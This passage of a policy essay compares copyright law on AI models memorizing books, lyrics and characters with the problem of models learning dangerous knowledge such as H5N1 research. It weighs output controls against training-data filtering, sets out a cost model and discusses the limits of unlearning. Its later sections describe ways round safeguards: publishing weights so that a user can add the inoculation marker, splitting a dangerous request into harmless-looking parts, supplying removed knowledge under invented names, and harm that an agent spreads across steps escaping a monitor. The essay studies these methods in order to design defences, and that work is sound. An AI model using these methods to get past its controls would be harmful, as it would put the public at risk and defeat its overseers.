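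Technology companies reply that weights hold only statistics about language. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point when he joked about the *Times* lawsuit that the paper should also sue a toothpick company, because if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert its length into letters, you can find that day's lead article. But the person measuring the toothpick supplies the article by choosing where to measure and how to translate, whereas a prompt of a few words cannot supply a whole *Harry Potter* novel. Calling the contents of the weights "statistics" doesn't help much either, since a compressed music file is also a set of numbers derived by mathematical analysis, and it is plainly a copy of the song.

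Probability is a harder problem for the argument. A DVD plays the same film every time, whereas a model might reproduce a passage in nine attempts out of ten, or in one out of a thousand. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, find little help in the statute or the case law, which never had to deal with stored information that might or might not produce a work. They predict that US courts will take a functional approach and find a copy in the weights only where it is straightforward to get the work out. They call this result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented AI companies in several of these cases, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*.)

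Under that approach, Llama 3.1 70B very probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, but most of the models Cooper and colleagues tested contain no copy of most of the books. Many cases would fall in between. Meeting the 0.1% threshold shows that a model has stored something, but a judge may doubt that a copy does an author much harm if it takes a thousand attempts to produce. There is now less reason for that doubt, because Cooper and colleagues report later work in which a single attempt was often enough to recover a nearly word-for-word version of passages close to the threshold.

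### The Snoopy problem

A model can also reproduce protected material without having memorized any single work. Matthew Sag named this the Snoopy problem, after the beagle in the *Peanuts* comic strip. *Copyright and AI Training*, a page on his website, describes it as a tendency to reproduce distinctive characters, which becomes stronger the more abstractly the law protects a character.

Copyright in a well-known character covers more than the individual drawings. Someone who draws Snoopy riding a camel may infringe even if Charles Schulz never drew that scene. An image model's training data may include thousands of pictures of Snoopy, on his kennel, on mugs and on greetings cards. The white dog with black ears stays the same while the backgrounds change, so the model learns the dog and can then draw him riding a camel.

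The new picture is not a near-exact copy of any training image, so it falls outside Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition. The model produced it by generalizing, which copyright law usually doesn't restrict, but what it generalized was Snoopy's appearance, which the law protects. Deleting the few drawings that the model reproduces most closely would not solve the problem, because the model would still learn what Snoopy looks like from the rest.

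### Munich and London

Two European courts ruled on trained models within a week of each other in November 2025 and appeared to disagree. The law firm Osler contrasts the decisions and expects an international consensus to take years.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, leaving a claim of secondary infringement. According to Popple and Acton (2026), Getty alleged that Stability had imported or distributed an "article", the model, which it knew or had reason to believe was an "infringing copy" of Getty's works.

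According to Adde (2026), Getty argued in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the model's weights were an infringing copy because making them would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done so in Britain. Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs. The High Court rejected the claim on November 4 because, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored a copy of Getty's works.

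The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI on November 11. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of lyrics by nine well-known German authors in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no training data, according to ICTRecht's *Memorisation and copyright infringement*. The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models, as translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), and that fixing them there was an act of reproduction. OpenAI had therefore infringed copyright through the model itself as well as through its answers. The court ordered the company to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

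OpenAI had also relied on an EU exception for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns. The exception lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the owner has opted out. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as confirming that the exception covers AI training, provided the training does not lead to memorization. A developer can't easily tell in advance whether it will meet that condition, because nobody can fully predict what a model will memorize.

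Some European lawyers think the Munich court went too far. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction to cover an accidental by-product of training, and so undermined the exception. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the court drew conclusions about the weights from evidence about outputs. But machine-learning researchers draw the same inference, and Cooper and colleagues call it uncontroversial in their field. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* describes the court's position as the prevailing view and reports that a minority think no one can identify a specific work among a model's parameters.

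The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court saw long passages of lyrics in the model's answers and asked how they had got there. In the London case, the claimant accepted that the model stored no photographs, so the court never had to decide how the law treats a model that does. A British court could follow *Getty* and still find that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter*.

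Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells lists OpenAI's appeal as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Getty has permission to appeal on whether an infringing copy has to contain a copy at all. Tobitt (2025) reports that the High Court judge said this point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". If Getty wins, a model trained abroad by methods unlawful in Britain could be an infringing copy there even if nobody can recover a picture from it.

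The Munich court has since applied its reasoning to music in a case GEMA brought against the song generator Suno. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. According to Conventus Law, the court answered that repeating an identical prompt does not steer a model towards a result, and it accepted one matching output per work as proof that the work was in the model.

### The EU Court of Justice

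*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court, but it may not settle the dispute over weights. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news sites, alleges that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and that the chatbot reproduced those articles in its answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court his non-binding opinion on November 3, 2026, and the court has not yet ruled.

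Advocate General Szpunar recommended that the judges decline to answer the questions about training. According to the press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), he considered the questions hypothetical because he saw no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He added that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training. In his *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his views on these matters are provisional.

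Szpunar wanted the court to concentrate on answers that Gemini writes after fetching a news article from the web. In these cases the text comes from the publisher's site when the user asks the question, and the model's weights need not contain any of it. Szpunar would ask whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall. He would also ask whether the answer only reports the facts or recognizably reuses the article's expression, to the point where the user no longer needs the original. Google would be responsible if such copying was inherent in its business model, or if the company had not taken credible and effective measures against it.

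### Data, weights and outputs

The law can therefore regulate the data a developer collects, the weights it produces from that data, and the outputs users receive. Alsup's ruling on Anthropic's pirated library was about the data. Szpunar's advice is mostly about outputs. The Munich court's ruling covered both the weights and the outputs, and its order would affect even a model that OpenAI kept on a German server and never let anyone use.

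*Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) argues that blocking a model's answers does not change the legal status of its weights, because the protected text stays in the file and someone with the right tools could recover it. It cites *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), in which a US appeals court found infringement in files of extra levels for the video game *Duke Nukem 3D*, even though the files contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions that told the game which pictures to show and where. Lemley and Cooper's functional approach might be more lenient toward a company that keeps its model on its own servers, if its filters prevent users from extracting a book's text.

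A developer who publishes the weights cannot use that defence, because users can run the model without the filters. Cooper and colleagues note that the fair use analysis also changes, since the developer is giving the stored copy to other people instead of using it internally. ICTRecht also argues that distributing a model makes the works inside it available to the public. Someone who downloads Llama 3.1 70B to translate emails also gets nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in its weights.

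## Does the copyright line hold for dangerous knowledge?

A developer can argue about the H5N1 paper much as Sag argues about books. When a model trains on the paper, no human learns how the virus came to spread through the air. Someone learns that only if the model later explains it. So the developer may train on the paper, and should focus on what the model tells people.

Some people already reason this way about copyright. Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant, argues in an article for the think tank CEPA that the law should treat training on copyrighted works as fair use and ask only whether a model's outputs infringe. Williamson's main reason is that models get better with more data, and that copyright restrictions would leave developers with a smaller and less culturally varied supply. The article doesn't discuss weapons, and Sag doesn't extend the theory of non-expressive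 use to them. Anyone who wants to apply the copyright line to dangerous knowledge needs a separate argument, which might go like this:

1. Dangerous know-how causes harm when it reaches someone who would use it.
2. Training a model delivers the know-how to nobody.
3. Training therefore causes no harm.
4. So the developer needs to control only the model's outputs.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition includes potential spread, a page of dangerous instructions in a locked drawer is already a hazard if somebody might open the drawer.

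Bostrom distinguishes several forms of dangerous information. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop alone, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent possibility, even if anybody could already read about it.

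The H5N1 paper could create data, idea and attention hazards. The list of mutations is data, and the discovery that the virus can adapt to spread through the air between mammals is an idea. A chatbot that picked this paper out of ten thousand on influenza would create an attention hazard because, as Bostrom points out, an attacker has a vast number of options to search through. A company therefore can't fully excuse a chatbot's answer by showing that the paper was already online.

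### Facts are the dangerous part

Copyright protects a paper's wording, but an attacker only needs its facts and methods, which copyright leaves free. If a chatbot reports the H5N1 mutations in its own words, the attacker gets the information they want and the journal's publisher has no copyright claim.

A 1994 case about photocopying shows how much copyright concerns differ from concerns about dangerous knowledge. Researchers at the oil company Texaco had copied scientific articles to keep on their shelves, and a federal appeals court held that this was not fair use. If they had written the results in their notebooks instead, they would have owed the publishers nothing. But notes on a dangerous paper are at least as dangerous as a photocopy, because the person who took them has already picked out the parts that matter.

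Sag argues that facts and abstract patterns taken from a work do not threaten its author, because they don't satisfy the public's demand for the author's expression. But facts and patterns are all an attacker wants. Sag also describes how Stable Diffusion, after training on many pictures of coffee cups, drew a cup that did not closely resemble any he could find among them. This reassures a copyright lawyer, because the model learned what cups look like without copying anyone's photograph. If a model learned virology in the same way, it would retain the principles by which viruses adapt but none of the sentences it was trained on. Such a model could be more dangerous than one that had only memorized the H5N1 paper, because it might apply those principles to a virus nobody had written about.

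Safety controls therefore have to work differently from copyright controls. Williamson quotes an instruction to Anthropic's Claude never to reproduce chunks of 20 or more words from web search results. Simple software could check for that by comparing strings of text, but it would miss the H5N1 findings if they were paraphrased, translated into Portuguese or put in a table. A safety control has to be based on what a passage would enable someone to do. This depends partly on what the person already knows, because a routine sentence from a textbook may supply the one step an attacker was missing.

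Wording can matter to safety too. Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for the risk that the way something is presented, such as in a vivid description, will trigger harmful states of mind that a dry account would not. A terrorist group's recruitment video might be harmful in this way even if it contained no useful facts. A model that rewrote a technical paper's methods section as clear instructions for beginners would add no new facts, but many more people could follow the result.

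A developer who trains on the H5N1 paper can't rely on copyright's main reason for letting machines learn freely, which is that nobody owns facts. Whether anyone owns a fact has no bearing on whether it is safe. This doesn't by itself justify filtering training data, because a filter also has to judge meaning, and has to do so before anyone has asked a question.

### Harm without a reader

In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the perforated paper rolls that operated player pianos were not copies of the music, because even an expert musician could not read a tune from the holes. The pianos still played the songs, and Congress changed the law the following year. The law professor James Grimmelmann (2016), in *Copyright for Literate Robots*, includes the case in a history of how copyright law has discounted copies that only machines can read.

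An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, resembles the piano in this respect. If an agent writes a program to break into a hospital's network and then runs it, patients may suffer even though no person reads the program. The training that made this possible would still be correctly classed as non-expressive, because no author's words reached an audience and the classification doesn't depend on whether anyone was hurt.

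Grimmelmann noticed this problem well before modern chatbots. If courts excuse machine reading because no human reads the copy, they take no account of what the machine is for. A program that scrambles Shakespeare and sports reports to trick spam filters then has as good a claim to fair use as the filters do. Grimmelmann also considers superintelligent machines, and asks which of the four fair use factors includes "existential risk to humanity". Unlike the spam example, this is speculation, and he admits that it is tentative.

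Copyright is also an unusual source for a general rule about machines. Google has argued that only computers read Gmail users' messages when it selects advertisements for them, and the US National Security Agency has argued that it does not "acquire" a private message until an employee reads it. Critics reply that automated reading can make an invasion of privacy worse, because computers are faster and more accurate. Grimmelmann knew of no other field of law that had accepted so completely that reading by robots does not count. Within a few years, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey reported in *Fair Learning* that even in copyright, rights owners and courts had begun to push back against the permissive attitude to machine copying.

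A defender of output controls can repair the argument by counting an agent's actions as outputs. The developer would then check the programs an agent runs, the messages it sends and the purchases it makes, as well as its answers to people. Swiss authorities did something similar when they seized a software bot that had bought drugs online, without addressing the philosophical questions about it.

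This is a good repair, but it makes output control a bigger job. An agent may take thousands of steps for every answer a person reads, and some dangerous knowledge may never appear in any single step. For example, an agent that handles purchasing for a laboratory might place five ordinary orders with five suppliers. If the danger lies in the combination, the knowledge shows up only in the agent's choice of what to buy. A monitor would have to understand the subject about as well as the agent does to see anything wrong.

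### Money after the fact

Even if training harms nobody, a developer can ignore what a model learns only if the output controls work. Anyone who gets past them can access everything the model has learned.

Some failures are tolerable in copyright because money can make up for most of the loss, but no payment would make up for the deaths in a pandemic. If a chatbot prints the heron passage despite its filters, the essayist can sue, and a court can order the company to stop. Anthropic paid authors about $3,000 a book to settle the claims over its pirated library.

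Sag would even excuse developers for some of the failures, holding them liable for an infringing output only if the user had not deliberately sought it or the developer could readily have foreseen and prevented it. On this view, someone who coaxes a chatbot through an unauthorized sequel to an Ian McEwan novel is using it much as they might use a typewriter, and the user is the infringer. That is sensible for a sequel. With a pathogen, the developer needs to stop the user who works hard to provoke an answer, because blaming that user afterwards would not prevent the deaths.

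In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil explains why the threat of damages is a limited deterrent here. If an AI system killed a million people, compensation would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. The developer therefore has no financial reason to care whether its system might kill a million people or ten million. A large enough disaster could also leave no working court to hear the case.

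The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between making people pay for accidents and regulating to prevent them. They are whether private parties or regulators know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the full harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. The harm from an engineered pandemic would exceed what those responsible could pay, which favors regulation. The chance of escaping a lawsuit probably does too, since investigators might never trace an outbreak to a conversation with a chatbot. But AI companies usually know more about their systems than regulators do, which is a reason to let them choose their own safeguards and hold them liable for mistakes. Weil gives that reason for preferring liability to detailed safety rules.

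Weil also addresses damages too large for a developer to pay. He argues that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. In his example, a system manipulates people into joining a dangerous drug trial. The injured patients could sue, and the company would also pay punitive damages for releasing a system capable of greater harm.

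How well liability for near misses works depends on how often they happen. Suppose a developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion for any one incident. Courts could in effect charge developers for a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to $100 billion if there were ten. Near misses may well be rare in the misuse of biology, because a failed attempt to make a pathogen might injure nobody and go unnoticed. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that developers would have too little incentive to reduce a risk where warnings are unlikely. He still thinks liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance, and in a later exchange he uses an AI system that helps terrorists build a bioweapon as an example of a risk borne by people other than the developer.

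Because the harm can't be compensated, there is a strong reason to act before it happens, but a classifier that blocks an answer also does that. On this argument, output controls must therefore be far more reliable than a copyright filter needs to be. Filtering the training data is justified only if output controls can't be that reliable, or if it would catch some of what they miss.

Mistakes in filtering are easier to correct. If a developer removes too much virology, Rathi and Radford expect that it could train the material back in fairly efficiently without starting from scratch, although an adversary would find this quite expensive. But some losses would be permanent here too. If a vaccine arrived six months late because a filtered model was less help to the team developing it, restoring the data would not undo the deaths caused by the delay.

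### Published weights

Some safety methods depend almost entirely on a control applied after the model has learned the dangerous material. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes token inoculation, which trains a model to give hazardous answers when a special marker comes before its reply and to refuse when the marker is missing. The company's software adds the marker, and a user who pastes it into a question still gets a refusal. The paper acknowledges that keeping the knowledge in the model is risky if someone gets round the mechanism, and it recommends using the technique as one layer among several.

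This arrangement could be sensible on a company's server. But if the company published the weights, which contain the knowledge, anyone who downloaded them would control the software that adds the marker and could reach the knowledge by adding the marker to every reply.

The claim that training gives know-how to no one is much weaker for an open-weight model. Training itself may still inform no one, but once the weights are published, anyone can use the model and what it learned. Copyright lawyers similarly ask whether a company that publishes weights containing most of a novel has distributed a copy of it. Someone who takes the copyright comparison seriously should therefore accept some control over what an open-weight model learns.

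Liability is also less useful after a developer publishes a model. Weil thinks an injured person could plausibly sue the original developer even if someone else had modified the model. But publishing a model can help rival companies catch up and push all the companies to work less carefully. Weil doubts that a court could hold the original developer responsible for an accident at another company.

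### What output controls have in their favour

The case for controlling outputs can start from the idea that learning wrongs nobody, without relying on copyright. A virologist who knows exactly how H5N1 adapts has not wronged anyone, and neither has a library that owns a paper on it. By this reasoning, if a model is trained on the same facts and never outputs them to a dangerous person, nobody has a complaint against its developer.

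Most hazardous knowledge also has good uses, and Rathi and Radford partly concede this even though they recommend filtering. They write that with dual-use information, developers really care about the capability users can reach, which makes filtering hard to get right. They still prefer filtering because current safeguards added after pretraining are neither robust nor effective. Their disagreement with supporters of output controls is therefore largely about engineering, and much of their case for filtering dual-use material would disappear if those safeguards became dependable.

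The best argument for output controls is that a developer can judge what someone intends only once they make a request. A developer who filters the H5N1 paper out of the training data has to make one decision for the poultry vet, the vaccine researcher and the terrorist. When a user asks a question, the developer can look at the rest of the conversation, the user's history and perhaps their credentials. This evidence is often poor because people lie about their purposes, but the developer has none of it when filtering.

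Supporters can also point out that free societies generally let people read. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* (2012), explain how the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends this freedom. Scanlon thinks a government may not restrict speech merely because it might persuade people that some harmful act is worth doing, since people who accepted such restrictions would give up the right to decide what to believe. But he allows a government to restrict speech that gives people the means to do harm, such as instructions for making nerve gas. Output control fits this view well because it leaves reading free and restricts whoever hands over the means.

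According to the notes, there may be no clean way to draw that line. Giving a bank robber the combination to the safe provides a means of robbing the bank. Telling the robber that the bank has lax security might also provide a means, or it might only be a reason to choose that bank. Much of virology is ambiguous in the same way. An explanation of why a mutation helps a virus spread is ordinary science, but it also hints at which mutation to try.

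Bostrom also thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because ignorance has its own dangers and societies probably invest too little in knowledge. He adds that secrecy has often served special interests, and that clumsy suppression can draw attention to the information, since an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the information is valuable. This last point also counts against output controls, because when a chatbot answers nine questions about influenza and refuses the tenth, the user learns which one matters. Bostrom thinks perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness is what he calls a norm hazard, the risk that each convenient exception will weaken a fragile habit of telling the truth.

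These arguments have weight, but the one about reading is weaker than it seems. A developer who filters the H5N1 paper out of training data changes only a commercial product, and people can still read the paper on the journal's website. A model is also not much like a single reader. A virologist can advise a few people a day, and may refuse or call the police, while a model can explain the same findings in millions of conversations at once.

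It is true that learning wrongs nobody, but a safety rule may have to deal with risk before anyone is to blame. A person who keeps a pet tiger wrongs nobody until it bites. The law still treats the tiger as abnormally dangerous and makes its owner pay for a bite even if the owner took reasonable care. Weil wants courts to treat advanced AI the same way.

These replies don't refute the argument about intent. No filter on training data can tell a vaccine researcher from a terrorist, so a developer who wants to help one and refuse the other will always need some control over outputs. But that doesn't show output controls are enough.

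### When possession is the crime

Possessing some material is a crime, whatever the holder does with it. In the United States and many other countries, this is true of sexual abuse images of children. A developer who collected them for training could not defend itself by promising that the model would never produce one.

For child abuse images, a rule about what a model learns is the natural one, and few supporters of output controls would object to it. The MIT notes touch on the reason in discussing *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling videos of animal cruelty. The comparison was with child abuse images, where the depiction is intrinsically related to the abuse. Somebody abused a child to make the image, so the wrong comes before any output and doesn't depend on what a later viewer does.

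Child abuse images show that it can make sense in principle to forbid a developer to train on something, however well it controls the outputs. But the reason for that rule does not apply to most hazardous knowledge, including the H5N1 paper. The virologists harmed nobody by writing it, anyone may own a copy, and its danger depends entirely on what people do after reading it. The case for filtering it out of training data therefore has to rest on the chance that later controls will fail.

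### An example with numbers

That chance can be weighed against the cost of a less knowledgeable model. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a company hosts a closed model that receives a million questions a year about a sensitive part of virology, ten of them from people who want to start a pandemic. Each dangerous answer to one of those ten questions creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Such an attack would cost $1 trillion, so the expected loss from each of those answers is $100 million.

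The company could train on everything and rely on output controls. If these fail for 5% of the malicious questions, the expected loss each year is:

10 × 5% × $100 million = $50 million

Alternatively, the company could filter its training data and use no output controls. The filter is imperfect, so the model still gives dangerous answers to 2% of the malicious questions, which costs $20 million. The model is also less useful to legitimate users. If they lose an average of $40 in value per question, that adds about $40 million, for a total of $60 million.

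On these figures output controls are better, although the comparison flatters them by ignoring the legitimate questions they would wrongly block. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Loss with output controls only | Loss with filtering only |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $50 million | $60 million |
| Output controls fail 10% of the time | $100 million | $60 million |
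| An attack costs $10 trillion | $500 million | $240 million |
| Legitimate users lose $10 per question | $50 million | $30 million |
| The filtered model still helps 5% of the time | $50 million | $90 million |

Filtering does better when

*m* × *h* × (*f* − *r*) > *b*

where *m* is the malicious share of questions, *h* is the expected loss from one dangerous answer, *f* is the failure rate of output controls, *r* is the rate at which the filtered model still gives dangerous help, and *b* is the value that legitimate users lose per question. (This treats almost all questions as legitimate.) With the original figures, the left side comes to $30 and the right side to $40.

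If a filtered model gives dangerous help as often as output controls fail, then *f* − *r* is zero and filtering is the worse choice, however large the catastrophe. If the filtered model helps attackers less often, filtering is the better choice whenever the catastrophe is large enough. People who disagree about filtering should therefore compare the two failure rates before they argue about how bad a pandemic would be.

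The answer also depends on numbers that nobody can measure precisely. If 14 questions in a million were malicious instead of ten, output controls would cost $70 million and filtering $68 million, but no company could reliably tell a rate of 14 in a million from a rate of ten.

The company could also use both safeguards. If a malicious user's chances of beating the two were independent, only 0.1% of malicious questions would succeed. The total cost would be $41 million, including the $40 million that legitimate users lose, which is less than with either safeguard alone. But users who can beat one safeguard may be more likely to beat the other. If everyone who could get dangerous help from the filtered model could also get past the output controls, 2% of malicious questions would still succeed and the total would be $60 million, the same as with filtering alone. Output controls alone would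 then be cheaper.

Publishing the weights changes the comparison more than anything in the table. Output controls would fail every time, for a loss of $1 billion. Filtering would also become less effective, because people could train some of the missing material back in. If the filtered model then helped with 30% of malicious requests, the loss would be $340 million. If every attacker managed to restore the missing knowledge, filtering would prevent nothing, and legitimate users would still lose $40 million.

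The company would weigh the costs differently from society because bankruptcy would limit its liability. Suppose it could pay at most $100 billion. With the original figures, its expected liability would be $5 million a year under output controls and $2 million under filtering, so filtering would save it only $3 million while costing its customers $40 million. If an attack would cost $10 trillion, those liabilities would be the same, but filtering would leave society $260 million a year better off. This gap in incentives, which worries Weil, would push the company towards output controls even where filtering was better for everyone else.

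Of these numbers, the loss to legitimate users and the dangerous help that remains are especially hard to estimate for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wanted their filtered models to keep comparable general knowledge, but a model could do that and still disappoint the few virologists who most need the missing material. As for the remaining help, *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, and that researchers do not fully understand how training data produces capabilities. A company can count the documents its filter removed, but that count doesn't measure how much a model can still work out from the rest.

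## The difference between removing documents and removing knowledge

Suppose a developer deletes every copy of the H5N1 paper from its training data, along with the news reports and review articles that repeat the findings. The model won't have been trained on those documents, but it may still be able to name mutations that help the virus spread through the air. It might work out part of the answer from other virology, or read the paper on the web when a user asks.

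*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that people often confuse. Removal means ensuring that chosen data has no influence on a model's weights. Suppression means making chosen content less likely to appear in the model's outputs, whatever the weights contain. Refusal training and output filters are forms of suppression.

The paper, whose more than thirty authors include Grimmelmann and Lemley, is mainly about unlearning. Much of the research on unlearning began with the EU's data protection law, which lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Researchers often describe retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data as the "gold standard" of unlearning. Filtering the data before training does the same thing in advance, so it shares any weakness of the gold standard.

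Its main weakness is that it works only on what Bogen and colleagues call observed information, the data a developer explicitly presents to the model during training. Models also acquire latent information, which they can derive from patterns across their data though no single document states it. If one document mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. (The inference could be wrong, since Carlos might join by video.)

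More complex latent information includes concepts such as gravity and abilities such as mathematical reasoning. A developer can search a dataset for a person's address and delete it, but deleting documents can't remove mathematical reasoning without removing other things too.

### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people hope to achieve with unlearning and what the methods can do. One is that suppression is no substitute for removal. If a law requires a company to delete someone's medical records from its training data, the company can't comply by teaching the model not to repeat them. The records have still influenced the weights, and an unusual prompt might bring them out.

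Conversely, removing documents doesn't guarantee that the model won't output what they contained. A company could delete every document containing a particular phone number and retrain the model, and the model could still produce that number because it has learned from millions of others what phone numbers look like. That would mostly be luck, but it would depend less on luck if the missing information followed from other things the model has learned.

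Removing documents from a model's training data doesn't fully control its outputs, which also depend on what the user types. Suppose a company retrains its model without one patient's records. A user who enters the patient's age, address and other public details might still get a correct guess about her illness, because the model learned from similar patients. Engineers usually test unlearning by prompting the model and reading its answers, which may reveal little about what remains in the weights or how the model would respond to a different prompt.

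Harm also depends on what people do with an output. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule might need help with only one reaction, which any chemistry teacher could explain. The answer would be harmless by itself, and no method that acts only on the model can control how the user combines it with the recipe.

Finally, both removal and suppression affect things nobody meant to target. A filter strict enough to stop an image model from drawing Spider-Man may also block parodies of him and drawings of other superheroes in red and blue. Removing a set of facts from the training data can change a model's answers to questions that seem unrelated, and developers can't reliably predict which answers will change.

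### Mickey Mouse and school chemistry

An image model can learn to draw a copyrighted character even when its training data excludes unlicensed images. The developers of CommonCanvas trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work. But people share photographs from Disney World under those licences, and some show Mickey Mouse. When prompted with "Mickey Mouse", the model draws a figure that a court could find substantially similar to Disney's.

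This is a version of Sag's Snoopy problem, but in a model whose developers had already excluded the obvious source. It also weakens an argument a developer might try in court, that an artist's pictures didn't cause an output if a model retrained without them still produces something similar. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because copies and imitations of the artist's work may remain in the data. A safety team could similarly conclude that a paper on H5N1 hadn't contributed to a model's answers because the model still gives them after the paper is deleted, when it may be able to do so because a review article repeated the findings.

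Bogen and colleagues give a safety example from high-school chemistry. The curriculum contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, even if no lesson mentions them. A formula isn't enough to make a molecule, but if the molecule is dangerous enough, the formula alone might be a risk. To keep a model from deriving any of these formulas, a developer might have to remove all high-school chemistry from its training data, which would be far too broad.

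In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) use a toy example to show why removing knowledge is difficult. Suppose a model defines a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. A developer who wants to remove the model's knowledge of tigers can delete that definition. But the model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes, which anyone can combine to reconstruct it. Deleting the concept of stripes as well would weaken the model's knowledge of zebras.

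The developers removed one source of information about Mickey but left another, the holiday photographs in which he was visible. A more thorough filter could have found and removed those too. A toxic molecule's formula, however, may appear nowhere in the chemistry lessons, so even a thorough filter that searches for it will find nothing. If a filtered model answers a dangerous question, its developer needs to know whether the filter missed a document containing the answer or no document contained it, because better searching can fix only the first problem.

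### Facts that no training document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, could combine scattered clues without help. In one experiment, they gave five large cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city about its distance and direction from places the model already knew. All those places were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement would reveal the city.

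Afterwards, the researchers asked the model what country City 50337 was in, or what people commonly ate there. None of the training statements answered such questions, and the prompts contained no distances. The model couldn't write out its reasoning before it replied. Across ten training runs, it still answered correctly consistently more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses.

In other tests, models trained only on individual coin flips could report how biased a coin was, and models trained on pairs of numbers could write down the function connecting them. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, which suggests that the trained model had made the inference during training and not when it answered. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them.

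Treutlein and colleagues intended the hidden city to represent a dangerous fact that a developer has censored, and the distances to represent clues left in documents such as ordinary laboratory protocols. The comparison is loose because the models already knew about Paris and only had to recognize it, whereas a properly filtered model would not already know the dangerous fact. The coin tests avoid this problem, since a model could not have learned the bias of an invented coin in pretraining. But even in those tests the model saw many clean examples relevant to one question, whereas the clues to a real biological hazard would be sparse, inconsistent and mixed in with everything else. The results were also unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions at all.

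*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this work with a later result by Betley and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could infer that behaviour and describe it when asked. So the ability isn't limited to cities and coins. When Treutlein and colleagues wrote, it was an open question how far the ability extends to complex scientific facts, and their experiments can't settle this for current models, which can usually reason before they answer.

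### Knowledge that comes back

A user can supply missing knowledge in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning", whether a developer removed the knowledge or the model never had it. Suppose a developer deletes every mention of bombs from the training data. A user can describe a bomb's properties under an invented name, and a model that still knows enough chemistry may be able to work out the rest. No unlearning method could have removed the deleted text more completely, because the model never saw it.

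*UnUnlearning* is a conceptual paper with no measurements of how often this would work. The threat it describes depends on who supplies the information. If a user pastes in the H5N1 paper, the model can help by explaining a difficult passage or adapting a method, but it hasn't revealed the findings, because the user already had them. If the model finds the paper with a search tool, the user may not have known it existed, and filtering has hidden very little from them.

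Shumailov and colleagues define a model's knowledge broadly enough to include the prompt and anything the model can retrieve, as well as what is in its weights. On that definition, connecting a filtered model to the web restores much of what the developer removed. A company that hosts the model can block certain pages or inspect what the tool brings back, but it is then relying on output-level safeguards again. Someone running an open-weight model can connect it to any search engine they like. (O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of supplying the missing material in an open-book test.)

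For these reasons, Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a deployed model's inputs and outputs. They expect this filtering to have limits too, because the meaning of a question depends on its context and a user can split a dangerous request into several harmless-looking ones.

### What stronger reasoning changes

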